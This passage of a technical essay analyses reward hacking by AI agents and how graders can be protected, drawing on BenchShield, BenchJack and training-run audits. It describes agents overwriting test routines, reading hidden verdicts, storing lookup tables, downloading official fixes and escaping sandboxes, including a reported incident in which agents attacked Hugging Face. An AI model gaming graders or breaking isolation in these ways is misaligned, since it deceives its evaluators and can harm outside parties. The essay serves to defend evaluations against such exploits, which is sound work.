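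The attacks continued through that one file. An attacking model used it to replace the number-comparison routine with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote a separate comparison routine, but the attacker found it in the running program and overwrote it. The fixer then moved the comparisons into the test code. Later attacks skipped tests or ended the program early. After the last repair, Claude Opus 5 tried three times to cheat on this task and failed each time, even though it could read the grader's source code. Three attempts are few, and each repair addressed one particular attack.

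All these attacks were possible because the submitted code and the tests ran together in one program. Zheng and colleagues describe two more cases of this kind, in which the agent did nothing forbidden during its run. One task was to write a program that judges whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. The submitted program searched the calling program's memory for the expected verdict and returned it. The other task was to write code that plans a two-legged robot's movements. The submitted code changed the file describing the robot so that its parts weighed almost nothing, and nearly any movement then passed the physics check.

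Cecchetti and colleagues anticipated in theory the case of the program that looked up its own verdict. They describe a faulty password checker that lets someone log in without knowing the password, because malicious code can pass the stored password in as the guess. Under their rule, a system should never endorse information that its supposed author could not have seen. The agent in the mathematics task had not seen the expected verdicts, so secrecy held throughout its run, but its submission read them later.

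A stronger integrity condition would exclude these exploits. Let the submission run in a process of its own, with no access to the grader's memory or files, and let x₁ to xₙ be the test inputs. The grader sends each input across and receives an answer, and the score is

S = G(h(x₁), …, h(xₙ), k).

G is the grader's calculation, which depends on the submission only through its answers. In effect, this applies integrity and secrecy a second time, with the submission in the agent's place. A sorting function fits this scheme well because it takes a list and returns a list. A `conftest.py` would have no effect, because no test runner runs on the submission's side.

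Many existing tests don't fit this scheme. A project's own tests usually import its code and call its internal functions, so separating the tests from the code would mean rewriting them. The scheme also assumes that the grader holds the standard of correctness. An agent that can edit that standard can change the task it is graded on. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) makes this point about programs that come with their own formal specification.

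### Secrecy lasts for one run at most

Training uses the score to update the agent. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes a model update at the end of each step, so the grader's private material has already influenced the model that produces the next runs.

A small example shows how far this can go. A task has ten hidden labels, each yes or no, and the score is the number of labels the agent gets right. The agent answers "yes" to item i with probability pᵢ. Its expected score J is the sum of pᵢ over the items whose label is yes and 1 − pᵢ over the others. Therefore

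∂J/∂pᵢ = +1 if label i is yes, and −1 if it is no.

The gradient that training follows is a list of the hidden labels. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of runs, so the signal is noisy. With enough runs, the model still learns all ten labels, even though the agent didn't see a label before submitting in any run.

New test inputs for every run would make memorised answers useless, but the agent could still learn patterns in how the grader chooses those inputs. If the sorting grader only draws lists of fewer than 50 numbers, training never penalises a function that leaves longer lists unsorted.

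Knowing how the grader works can make an agent much better at cheating. Zeng and colleagues moved the grading of 53 KernelBench tasks to a separate machine and ran the timing in a separate process. GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated successfully in 0% of attempts without the grader's source code and in 96.9% with it. Because the model had the complete source, 96.9% is probably closer to an upper limit on what training could teach than to a forecast. But in this case the separation worked almost entirely because the attacker didn't know the grader's code.

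Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows how a cipher works and lacks only the key. Designers of graders could likewise assume that the agent knows the grader's code and lacks only the inputs drawn for the current run.

### BenchShield's lifecycle

BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues' system and the source of several examples above, is the most developed attempt to make these requirements checkable by machine. It divides every evaluation into six stages: setup or reset, the agent's work, handoff, computation of the outcome, collection of the reward, and release of logs and feedback. Six structural dimensions, I1 to I6, cover what must not go wrong during these stages, and a seventh, I7, concerns meaning.

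| Dimension | Requirement | A violation in the sorting task |
|---|---|---|
| I1 Observation | Protected material stays hidden from the agent | The agent opens the file of expected outputs |
| I2 Authority | The agent controls nothing that belongs to the grader | The agent edits the test file |
| I3 Handoff | The agent's work reaches the grader only as declared output | The agent leaves behind an altered code library that the grader loads |
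| I4 Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grader | The agent writes "20 out of 20" into the results file |
| I5 Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and skipped tests never count as success | The function ends the test program early, and the grader finds no failures |
| I6 Release and reset | Logs and leftovers carry nothing protected to an agent or into a later run | A log prints the hidden lists, and the next agent reads it |
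| I7 Semantic adequacy | A passing result means what the designers intended | The agent submits a lookup table |

I1 covers secrecy, and I2, I3 and I4 each cover part of integrity. I6 extends both conditions to what passes between runs, although it can't stop the reward itself from carrying information. I5, the rule that a failure must never count as a pass, goes beyond both conditions. If a function gets full marks by crashing the test program, it will get them every time, so integrity holds, and the agent needs no secrets to do this. I5 is still as general as the others.

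BenchShield describes a run as a sequence of events. In each event, a resource becomes visible to someone, someone changes a resource, a declared object crosses to the grader, the grader runs on certain inputs, the system reads a score from some source, or the system releases information. A state of the model consists of the current stage and the facts accumulated so far. A state is bad if it violates any of I1 to I6, but I7 is not included in this test. Judgements about meaning are included only as annotations, which may flag a run but cannot change the record of events.

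BenchShield's rules are simpler than noninterference because they apply to one run at a time, while noninterference compares pairs of runs. They are also stricter in some ways. An agent that adds a harmless comment to the test file doesn't change the score, so it satisfies the integrity equation but still violates I2. Rust's compiler similarly rejects some safe programs to enforce a condition it can check.

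### What the model check proves

Zheng and colleagues wrote the model in TLA+, a language for describing a system by its states and the steps between them. A companion program called TLC then visits every state the model can reach from the start. The search is feasible because the model leaves out individual commands and files. A model with six stages and eight yes-or-no facts, for instance, has at most 6 × 2⁸ = 1,536 states.

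They use TLC for three checks. The first is that a safe configuration never reaches a bad state. The second is that when they switch on a vulnerability, such as a test file the agent can write to, TLC should find a sequence of events that leads to a bad state. This confirms that the invariants can fail. The third, called a non-vacuity check, tests the earlier requirement that at least one honest route remain open.

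Within the model, the result covers every possible order of events, including any that a hostile agent might arrange, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular computer. If the model classifies the test file as out of the agent's reach, somebody still has to make sure that the real file has the right permissions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and name two places where the model is too coarse. It treats a declared output as a single object, so it cannot represent an exploit hidden inside one. It also treats the public web, or a mailbox the agent is allowed to search, as public, even when it contains an answer.

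BenchShield tries to narrow this gap with evidence from the real system. Before a run, it builds a graph of which components can read, write or execute what. It then uses the graph to trace the agent's control, protected information, failures, and leftovers from earlier runs. A route from the agent to the grader's files counts as a finding even if no agent has used it. During the run, probes in the surrounding software record events, and the checker updates its state with each one. A run receives the verdict "Checked" only if the evidence supports every applicable check. Other verdicts mark an open route that the agent apparently didn't use, a forbidden route that it tried or used, and evidence too incomplete to decide.

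Recording a violation is weaker than preventing one. Most of the prevention comes from ordinary measures such as file permissions and separate containers. The checker can also stop a forbidden step before the grader computes a score, much as a bounds check halts a program before a bad memory access.

### Does the task binding smuggle the task back in?

The general rules refer to "protected material" and "declared output", so each task needs a configuration, which Zheng and colleagues call a task binding, to connect these terms to actual files. Their example is the telecom task from the first section, in which an agent had to group billing records by customer. Its binding marks the true labels as visible only to the grader and the billing records as visible to the agent. It allows network access but forbids the published copy of the labels, and it names one file of groups as the only handoff.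 It also includes the review question of whether the agent inferred the groups from the records or copied them.

BenchShield fills in much of this from the task's files, and the task's writers supply what it can't determine. They cannot change the rules or declare a bad state acceptable. If they leave something out, the gap remains visible in the results and doesn't hide a dangerous route.

Rust programmers supply information too. They declare types and sometimes lifetimes, which specify how long a reference has to remain valid. These declarations don't make memory safety specific to one program, but they differ from the binding in what happens after a mistake. A wrong lifetime in ordinary Rust leads to a compiler error or an unnecessarily strict program, never to a memory bug. If a task's author mislabels the answer file as visible to the agent, however, the checker can approve a run in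 which the agent reads the answers. BenchShield uses language models to look for such mislabelled files, and they may add a warning, but they aren't guaranteed to catch the mistake. The binding is therefore more like an unsafe block, where the compiler relies on the programmer to make sure that operations it can't check are safe.

A list of permitted outputs that is too short is easier to notice than one that is too long, because it breaks honest work. In one of the tasks that Zeng and colleagues hardened, a proposed list allowed all 11 known solutions when they were replayed. A model then solved the task afresh, and its legitimate solution failed because it needed a file missing from the list. The fixer added the file. An overly long list may go unnoticed until an agent exploits it, which favours starting with an empty list and adding only what honest solutions turn out to need.

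The entries in the telecom binding also require different amounts of knowledge. An author who names the file of groups as the handoff must know what the agent is supposed to submit, but not what a good grouping looks like. The same goes for marking the grader's folder as private. The question about inference and copying depends on the purpose of the exercise, and Zheng and colleagues rightly place it under I7. The ban on the published labels falls in between, because somebody has to know that the answers are on the web and where, and the ban would not cover a second copy elsewhere. If the binding is right, the property is about as independent of the task in a closed environment as memory safety is of the program, but with open network access, secrecy depends on what others have published about the task.

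### The remaining conditions

The candidate handles hostile agents well. BenchShield's threat model assumes the agent can issue any command, edit any file it can reach and adapt to feedback, and neither equation depends on the agent having good intentions. Machines can also enforce the candidate. Operating systems have separated users and processes for decades, and I1 to I6 require no judgement about the quality of the work once the binding is in place.

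Showing that every exploit in the class violates the property is harder. If "structural exploit" means reaching something the agent was not meant to reach, and the property forbids exactly that, the claim is true only by definition. The program that read the expected verdict and the one that lightened the robot provide some test of the claim. Both are structural exploits under the definition used here, yet BenchShield's record of the agents' actions contained no violation of I1 to I6. Language models that examined the submitted files caught both. The stronger condition, under which a submission can only answer questions, would have blocked both routes. It would not have fully fixed the mathematics submission, because that agent had also invented the experimental results it was supposed to report.

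Protecting the evaluation seems to place a moderate burden on honest work. Atinafu and Cohen measured 25% to 31% more running time when they locked the evaluation for agents free to edit the code. On 102 command-line tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's rate of honest success was 93.1% before they separated the grader and 94.4% after. But these figures exclude tasks that had failed their checks after separation. From another collection, they kept 155 of 241 tasks. Some of the other 86 may have been too hard for the model that did the checking, but separation may have broken others. For example, a task whose result is a running server has no obvious file to copy to a fresh machine. The non-vacuity check offers little protection against such losses, since it requires only one honest route to survive.

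The trusted base is large. It contains the operating system, the container software, the evaluation host and BenchShield itself, whose instrumentation comes to about 34,000 lines of Python. Zheng and colleagues report a case in which an agent exploited the container software. The agent was working on a puzzle from the game Civilization VI and lacked permission to write to the folder where the grader looked for answers. It found that the service managing its container accepted commands from inside the container without a password, so it had the service write the file. A later validity check rejected the file, and the agent scored zero.

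The service did not appear in any of the task's files, and the task's developers had no reason to know about it. Every benchmark with the same sandbox configuration had the same hole, so one fix to the sandbox would close it for all of them, just as fixing a compiler fixes every program it builds.

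## How many observed exploits does protecting that path remove?

Memory safety was worth the effort because memory bugs made up about two thirds of serious vulnerabilities. A comparable figure for reward exploits would require a representative sample, and nobody seems to have one. The best substitutes are an audit of popular benchmarks, a collection of labelled runs, and a record of repairs from a large training run. Their figures differ, partly because each is a count of something different.

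### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent works out how the benchmark computes its scores, searches for known types of flaw, and then writes an exploit meant to score as high as possible without solving any of the tasks. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model under test. But BenchJack reads the benchmark's source code while preparing the attack, which an ordinary agent usually can't do.

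The ten benchmarks contain 8,614 tasks, ranging from software engineering to web browsing. BenchJack's exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task. The exploit worked on all the database tasks, but its overall success rate on AgentBench was below 90%.

The audit recorded 219 distinct flaws in eight classes, which Wang and colleagues had derived from earlier incidents. The last column below counts the benchmarks for which they list the class as a major flaw, and some benchmarks have two major flaws.

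| Class | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| V1 Isolation failure | Agent and grader share an environment or a process | 4 |
| V2 Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| V3 Remote code execution | The grader executes or parses data that the agent controls | 2 |
| V4 Prompt injection | Text in the answer sways a language model acting as judge | 0 |
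| V5 Weak string matching | Keywords or loose patterns earn credit | 1 |
| V6 Gaps in evaluation logic | Something easier than the task earns full credit | 1 |
| V7 Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results the agent can influence | 4 |
| V8 Excessive permissions | The agent has root access, open internet access or similar | 0 |

V5 and V6 are mostly semantic flaws, because the grader checks too little. The other classes concern what the agent can reach, or how its output reaches the grader. Each of the ten benchmarks had a major flaw from V1, V2, V3 or V7. On this evidence, protecting the path from agent to score would have blocked at least part of the main exploit in every benchmark.

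However, the method favours that result, because BenchJack looks for exploits that work on as many tasks as possible and a shared process exposes every task. Wang and colleagues found that most flaws affected either a single task or an entire benchmark, and that V3 and V6 flaws were numerous but needed separate work for each task. An agent trying to pass one task needs only a gap in that task's tests, so the exploits agents find could be quite different from BenchJack's.

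### New attacks on patched benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions from scratch, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

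The four benchmarks started with better designs, including stronger isolation and deterministic scoring. Three rounds of attack and repair cut the share of hackable tasks to below 10% in all four, and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that this attacker found no more exploits, although Wang and colleagues call those two benchmarks unhackable.

Zheng and colleagues ran BenchJack and BenchShield on tasks that agents had already exploited, and checked whether each identified the complete chain of flaws behind each exploit. Over five trials, BenchJack identified 23% of the chains on Terminal-Bench 3, 25% on SkillsBench and 94% on ClawsBench, while BenchShield identified 77%, 88% and 100%. The comparison may be unfair to BenchJack, because BenchShield's developers ran BenchJack with exploit generation switched off and scored both systems in BenchShield's categories. Still, a failed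 BenchJack attack is hard to treat as proof of safety if BenchJack misses most of the chains that agents exploited on two of the three benchmarks.

### Exploits from actual runs

The exploits in that comparison come from a collection that Zheng and colleagues drew from more than 31,000 public runs. These include 23,648 runs on SkillsBench, which tests specialised skills, and 7,834 on ClawsBench, which simulates office software. The rest come from checks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3 ran on its tasks. The team kept 456 runs with complete records, and three annotators reviewed each one. They found reward hacking in 314 runs, which contained 419 episodes across 178 task packages (a task's files and configuration).

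Although 314 out of 456 is 69%, that figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because the 456 runs are not a random sample and people deliberately elicited the exploits in some of them. SkillsBench and ClawsBench have 62 confirmed cases in 31,482 runs, or 0.2%. That is a lower bound, because nobody reviewed most of the other runs, and we can't tell from this collection how much higher the true rate is.

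The annotators also counted failed attempts, so some of the 419 episodes are not reward exploits in the strict sense. The benchmarks' records almost never show whether an attempt affected the reward.

The median first exploit attempt in the collection came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came 76% of the way through, after the agent had done legitimate work. Many exploits combined several flaws. In 24 episodes, control over something that belonged to the grader (I2 in BenchShield's scheme) led to a score from an untrusted source (I4). In 21, it led to a failure that counted as a pass (I5). In another 13, undeclared material reached the grader (I3), and a failure again counted as a pass (I5).

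### What isolation would have stopped

Zheng and colleagues examined which of the recorded exploits each of six common protective measures would have made impossible on its own. Running the grader in a separate environment was by far the most effective, removing between 82% and 95% of the exposed packages on each of dimensions I1 to I4 (hidden information, control of the grader, the handoff and the source of the score). No other measure removed any routes on I3, I4 or I6, which covers leaks between runs.

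Simpler measures achieved part of this. Hiding the grader's files until grading time gave most of the benefit on I1, which suggests that most leaks were files left in the agent's environment. Running the agent without special privileges removed about half of I1 and I2, and making the task's files read-only removed a third of I2. Restricting system calls and blocking the network each removed only 2%.

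No measure had any effect on I5 or on I7, which asks whether a passing result means what the designers intended.

The 82% to 95% figures cover only I1 to I4, so they are not the share of all reward hacking that a separate grader stops. A package counts as removed on I1 if the measure blocks every recorded exploit of that package that involved I1, but the same package may still have an exploit that depends only on I7.

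They also come from analysing old exploits, and nobody attacked the newly isolated tasks. The patches in the BenchJack study looked excellent by that standard too, since they stopped nearly every exploit on record. Isolation should hold up better than those patches because it also closes routes that no agent has tried, though an agent that loses one route can look for another.

Even perfect protection of I1 to I6 would leave the exploits that only I7 reveals, such as the program that looked up its own verdict and the one that lightened the robot. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of exploit empirically the largest class of real reward hacking. If each of the 419 episodes has one primary dimension out of seven, the largest class must contain at least 60 of them. The real number could be much higher.

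The share of exploits removed also depends heavily on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 3, I7 and I2 were the most common primary routes. Exploits on SkillsBench were split between I1 and I7, while nearly every exploit on ClawsBench involved I1, because its simulated services hold protected data. Structural protection might therefore remove almost all the recorded exploits on one benchmark and leave a large share on another. Since 252 of the 314 runs with reward hacking came from Terminal-Bench 3, any overall percentage would mostly describe that benchmark.

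A different kind of separation aims to improve the grader itself. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 32,112 generated training tasks for agents that operate desktop and web software. One agent builds the starting state and an example of the finished state. Another writes the grader from the task description and the two states, without access to the scripts that produced them. If a single agent did both jobs, its grader would tend to check whether the solver had followed the procedure in its own scripts. Hiding the scripts does not prevent the second agent from writing a weak test, however. The paper describes reward hacking as "mitigated by construction", but its limitations section acknowledges that overly loose checks can remain.

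### Failures that count as passes

Isolation can't fix I5 because the problem lies in how the grader interprets a result. I5 still isn't a semantic problem, since a general rule about scoring rather than access can deal with it.

Suppose the grader for the sorting task subtracts failures from a perfect score:

S = 1 − (number of failures)/20.

A function returns three correct lists and then shuts down the test program. The grader has recorded no failures, so S = 1. Now suppose the grader adds up confirmed passes instead:

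S = (number of tests that finished and passed)/20.

The same function gets 3/20. A test that crashed, timed out or never ran contributes nothing. This works for a sorting function, a web server or a compiler, and nobody has to anticipate the different ways to interrupt a test. The rule depends on I4, because the agent can still fake the score if its submission can write "passed" into the record of test results.

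The zero for isolation on I5 probably understates its benefit as well. In the 34 episodes described above that ended in I5, the agent had first gained control of something through I2 or passed undeclared material through I3. A separate grading environment removes most of the exposure on both dimensions, so it would presumably have interrupted many of these chains. An agent that reached the scoring flaw some other way could still exploit it.

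### Repairs during a training run

Benchmarks show what agents do over a limited number of runs, while training searches for much longer. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 environments. They audited the runs every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions at a time. During training they merged 305 fixes into the code of 114 environments. Many of these dealt with crashes or faulty tasks, but six categories concerned reward hacking:

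| Category | Example | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Feedback on a failed attempt lists the hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant-answer floors | A program that always reports an error earns much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A server supposedly written in Rust starts a Python server | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The project's version history contains the fix | 14 |
| Reward design | The reward rises with the number of tool calls | 11 |
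| Lookup tables | A program stores the outputs for public test inputs | 2 |

Reference leakage and recoverable solutions are structural, and they account for 74 of the 118 entries, or 63%. The other categories are mainly semantic. The similarity between 63% and the share of vulnerabilities that memory safety removed means little, because one environment can appear in several rows and the table counts repaired environments, regardless of how often agents exploited each flaw or how much they gained. Many of the leaks also gave agents the answer in ordinary feedback, without any effort.

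Agents can find new attacks after a repair. In OpenSWE, a collection of programming tasks, agents could find the official fix in the project's version history until Zarov and colleagues removed it. In a later audit, agents instead downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Blocking the network removed only 2% of the recorded exploits in Zheng and colleagues' analysis, because most of them were local. In OpenSWE, the network became an important route for exploits once the local route was gone. A measure that removes few exploits on its own may therefore be essential in combination with others. Some tasks need to download packages, so the team couldn't always disconnect the agents. They built a proxy that allows or denies individual requests, and they had to block some package registries from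 serving the task's own project, because later versions contained the fix.

### Semantic exploits with general remedies

The same training run produced a much larger version of the lookup table from the sorting example. The task was to write a C compiler, and the environment contained both the test programs and an existing compiler, gcc. One agent ran gcc on these programs and stored the outputs. The grader already renamed variables and changed the spacing to prevent this, but the agent's table ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

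Stronger alterations, such as adding redundant brackets, made the table miss 98.6% of the time. Zarov and colleagues consider generating new programs for each build to be the complete fix. Testing on fresh inputs applies to many tasks, but somebody still has to write a generator for C programs.

One environment, built on cryptographic test cases, used a more general remedy for constant answers: it multiplied the share of valid inputs that a program accepted by the share of invalid inputs that it rejected. A program that accepts everything rejects no invalid inputs, so it scores zero. But a program that flips a coin gets half of each kind right on average and receives about a quarter of the available credit. Zarov and colleagues calculated that such a program would have scored around 12,200, eight times the score of a partial reference implementation.

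They replaced this kind of scoring with chance-corrected measures such as Youden's J:

J = a + b − 1.

A program that ignores its input and accepts with probability q has, on average, a = q and b = 1 − q, so its expected score is q + (1 − q) − 1 = 0 for every q. Guessing without looking at the input can never do better on average, whether the inputs are digital signatures or graphics programs. The scoring rule therefore eliminates one small class of semantic exploits. It does so only for tasks with a yes-or-no verdict and correct labels, and a program can still score well by relying on a superficial feature of the input.

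These cases also complicate the rule that failures never score. In an environment for writing a WebAssembly interpreter, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, because the correct output for many of the tests was an error. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that result. A grader must therefore distinguish an error that the task calls for from a breakdown of the test itself, and only the task's specification defines which errors are correct.

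If a server fault during training keeps the grader from assessing a run and the run gets a score of zero, the algorithm discourages whatever the agent did, even if the work was good. Zarov and colleagues recommend repeating or dropping such runs. But an agent that can break the grader could then avoid bad grades by causing errors, so they rejected a design in which grading stopped whenever one of its safeguards failed.

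### Fixing a property or blocking a command

Zarov and colleagues draw several lessons from their repairs, one of which is "Close the property, not the symptom." Their best example concerns tasks that require writing a program from scratch in a particular language. One agent was supposed to write a Redis server, a kind of database, in Rust, but its program only started a Python server. The grader should have run the program in a restricted environment that prevented this, but that environment had never worked, and the grader had silently run the program without it.

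Repairing the restricted environment would not have been enough. It limits what a program can do while running, but, as Zarov and colleagues point out, a program can contain a complete interpreter or a table of answers. They check the source code and the build process instead. For Rust, they forbid unsafe code, reject programs that import functions for starting other programs, and inspect every outside component that goes into the result. Unsafe Rust can start another program in a way the other checks would not detect, so the language's safety guarantee directly helps to prevent a reward exploit here.

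The resulting property covers a family of tasks and doesn't require a list of known tricks. It is still less general than memory safety, because it applies only when the instructions demand a program written from scratch, and the team needed different checks for another language, OCaml.

IQuest Research describes a more reactive approach in *IQuest-Q1* (2026), its report on an open model for command-line work. Before training, its developers clean version histories and remove files that could reveal solutions. During a run, software blocks commands that try to retrieve existing solutions, using rules the developers wrote after observing how agents cheated. After each run, automated checks and language models look for cheating, exclude confirmed cases from the training data, and supply new cases for the blocking rules.

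A rule based on a known command may miss another command with the same effect, as in OpenSWE, where agents replaced a search of the version history with a download. But such rules are quick to write and can be useful where a broader restriction would block legitimate work. *IQuest-Q1* deletes the version history when a task doesn't need it and checks commands only when a task does, as some Terminal-Bench tasks do. For ProgramBench, it builds a new container that holds only the documentation and a compiled version of the program to reproduce, so an agent can't find the original source code there with any command.

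### When the isolation fails

All these structural protections depend on a trusted base. Zarov and colleagues assume that agents can alter almost anything inside the sandbox, so they keep the reference answers on a separate server and enforce network rules from outside. They still have to trust that server, the network proxy and gVisor, the software that separates the sandbox from the host machine. Agents tested these limits in 25 environments, for example by trying to stop the process that ran their commands. The attempts ended the agents' own sessions, and the team found no case of an agent obtaining credentials. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, two of the 178 task packages involved an escape through the service that controls the container.

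A far more serious failure occurred in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), its own agents left the test environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating. METR judged that they attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

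This makes the isolation harder to take for granted, but it doesn't refute the guarantee that certain exploits are impossible as long as the isolation holds. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the isolation in a single run, a million independent runs have about a 63% chance of including at least one break. A construction therefore withstands repeated attempts only as long as its trusted base does. Training may also make escapes more common if they earn high scores.

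Closing the easier routes can make attacks on the isolation more likely, because an agent that can neither solve a task nor exploit its grader has nothing else left to attack. Browser developers face a similar problem with hostile JavaScript, and they use several layers of protection so that an attacker has to defeat more than one. In an evaluation, the machine running the agent should likewise contain no answers or credentials and have no access to the grader, even if the sandbox is supposed to make them unreachable.

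## Can an exploit be recognised without knowing the task?

Stronger isolation doesn't prevent exploits that cross no boundary. Ruling those out in general would require a test that separates them from honest work in any environment. No such test can exist, by a short argument that also applies to some exploits that do cross a boundary.

### Two designers and one run

Suppose two designers use the same environment and grader but want different things, and an agent produces a run that is honest work for the first designer and an exploit for the second. Any procedure that examines only the environment, the grader and the run has the same inputs for both designers, so it returns the same verdict for both and is wrong for one of them.

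Randomising D's answer doesn't help. If D answers "exploit" with probability p, it errs with probability p for the first designer and 1 − p for the second. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. More computing power doesn't help either, because the input doesn't contain the fact that decides the answer. This differs from undecidability, which limits what a procedure can work out from its input.

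In the sorting example, one designer wants a function that sorts any list. Another wants the fastest possible answers from a device that will only ever receive the same 20 lists. A lookup table is a good solution for the second designer. Even rewriting the tests isn't always an exploit. Zhong and colleagues instruct a model to cheat so that they can repair the grader, so a model that edits the test file has done what they asked.

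The designers might give different instructions, which D could read. If those instructions settle whether the code is an exploit, D knows the task, as the argument says it must. Often the instructions don't settle this. For example, both designers could ask for "a function that returns these lists in order".

An out-of-bounds write can be recognised without knowing the program's task. The program that copied a customer's PIN put the fifth digit in cell 104, although its block ended at cell 103. Those two numbers are enough to show that the write was out of bounds. It would still have been out of bounds if the programmer had wanted a fifth digit to turn customers into administrators.

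Whether the write did any harm depends on what the programmer wanted, but memory-safe languages don't try to determine that. Their designers chose a class of errors that they could define without mentioning harm, and it happened to contain most of the serious vulnerabilities. The two-designers argument is compatible with rules of this kind, such as one that protects the grader's files. It excludes a general rule that forbids all reward exploits and nothing else, because the definition of a reward exploit refers to the intended task.

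### Ten tests and two ways to pass them

Zheng and colleagues describe two real runs of BenchShield's telecom task, in which an agent has to group billing records by customer. One agent wrote a program that inferred the groups from the records, while the other copied the true labels from the task's public repository. Both passed all ten tests and received the full reward of 1.00.

To tell these runs apart, someone has to look at each run and know whether the agent was allowed to use the published labels. A better comparison with the true groups would not help, because a copied answer can be fully correct and the submitted file does not record how the agent produced it.

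The benchmark's designers forbade it because they wanted to know whether an agent could infer the groups. But a phone company with the same records and the same ten tests might just want correct groups, wherever they came from. If somebody had already published them, an agent that found them would save the company work.

| Run | Score | Published labels forbidden | Published labels allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
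| The agent infers the groups from the records | 1.00 | Honest | Honest |
| The agent copies the published labels | 1.00 | Exploit | Honest |

In the bottom row, the commands, the download, the submitted file and the score are identical in both cases. Only the designer's permission differs.

BenchShield gets this permission from the task's author, through the task binding. An author who exposes answers on purpose can add an authorisation file naming the channel and the material's purpose. The file changes the verdict on the download without changing the general rules.

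### Labelling every resource

One reply to the argument is to supply the missing fact for every task by giving D a fourth input L, a list of what the agent may read and change. The benchmark's designers and the phone company have different lists, so D can now be right for both without anyone having to judge the quality of the grouping.

However, designers with identical lists can still disagree about whether something is an exploit. Suppose two companies both forbid the published labels. One needs only this month's groups, while the other wants a program it can reuse next month. An agent reads the records and writes down the groups one by one. It opens nothing forbidden and passes all ten tests, but the second company doesn't get the program it wanted.

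A further entry could require a reusable program, but two designers who agree on that could still disagree about how accurate the program must be on new records. Each added entry settles one disagreement, but another can arise. This ends only when the inputs fully determine the intended task, at which point D depends on a complete description of each task.

Some resources are also hard to label in advance. Zheng and colleagues point out that the same web page may be legitimate evidence in one task and leak the answer in another. An agent with a search engine can reach far more pages than anyone could label. Labels work best in a closed environment, where its author can list everything the agent might find.

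### Forbidding every doubtful route

Memory-safe languages are strict in uncertain cases, and an evaluation could likewise block any route that some designer might object to. Cutting off the network would prevent agents from copying the published labels, but it would also prevent the phone company's agent from doing what the company wanted.

Let X(T) be the set of runs that count as exploits when the intended task is T. A rule that removes exploits for every task has to forbid

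X(T₁) ∪ X(T₂) ∪ X(T₃) ∪ …

over all possible intended tasks. Taken literally, this forbids every high-scoring run, since one can always imagine a designer who wanted something else. A practical rule would cover only common objections. Its cost then depends on how many other designers want the forbidden thing. Few people who set a programming test want the agent to edit the test file, so a ban costs little. A ban on internet access costs much more, as Zarov and colleagues found with tasks that had to download packages.

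Rust programmers can usually rewrite a program that the compiler rejects, but an agent that needs a document from the web may have no other way to get the information. Benchmark designers can avoid this problem by choosing tasks that need no doubtful source. A company with real work to do has less freedom to choose its tasks.

### Asking a model that has read the task

A language model could judge from the task description and the run whether the agent cheated. It would probably classify copying a benchmark's answers as cheating, even if the description doesn't forbid it. The two-designers argument doesn't rule out such a judge, because the judge uses knowledge of the task. But the judge can be wrong, so it doesn't provide a guarantee.

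Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield's runtime system, which combines structural checks with language-model auditors. They chose 60 tasks where inspecting the task's files could not establish whether an agent had used a flaw. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. Among those 126 runs, it wrongly flagged 3 of 40 runs by honest agents as cheating, and none of the 34 runs that executed the tasks' reference solutions. It also classified 2 of 52 exploit runs as ones where the agent had not used the flaw, although it never labelled an exploit run as clean.

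For comparison, a language model given the task, the agent's transcript and the result, but no records from the surrounding infrastructure, was right only 36% of the time. Recognising an exploit evidently requires knowing what happened as well as what the designers wanted. A transcript may not show which files entered the grader or where the score came from. The comparison doesn't show how much the auditors contributed to the 96%, because BenchShield also used its structural checks.

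When exploits are rare, most of the runs a judge flags can be honest even if its error rates are low. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 runs contain an exploit, and the judge has BenchShield's error rates, wrongly flagging 3 in 40 honest runs and missing 2 in 52 exploits. It would catch about 96 exploits and flag about 743 honest runs, so 89% of its flags would be false. The rate of false flags on ordinary tasks could be quite different, because BenchShield's rate comes from only 40 runs, all on tasks with a known exploit.

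People who know the task don't always agree either. Zheng and colleagues had to resolve disagreements among their three annotators. They also found that benchmarks differ on whether reward hacking includes failed attempts, minor breaches of the rules, and honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit. A model judge therefore needs to be told which convention applies.

### Access control has the same problem

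Web developers have long dealt with broken access control, a kind of flaw that depends on which users are meant to see or do what. OWASP, a software-security foundation, ranks it first in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), as it did in the previous edition in 2021. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of the 40 weaknesses in this category. Injection, which includes SQL injection, fell from third place to fifth.

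A piece of code might take a record number from a web address and return the record without checking who is asking. This is correct in a public library catalogue, but the same code in a clinic's appointment system exposes patients' data. OWASP's definition of access control, which the Secure Controls Framework reproduces, accordingly refers to users' "intended permissions".

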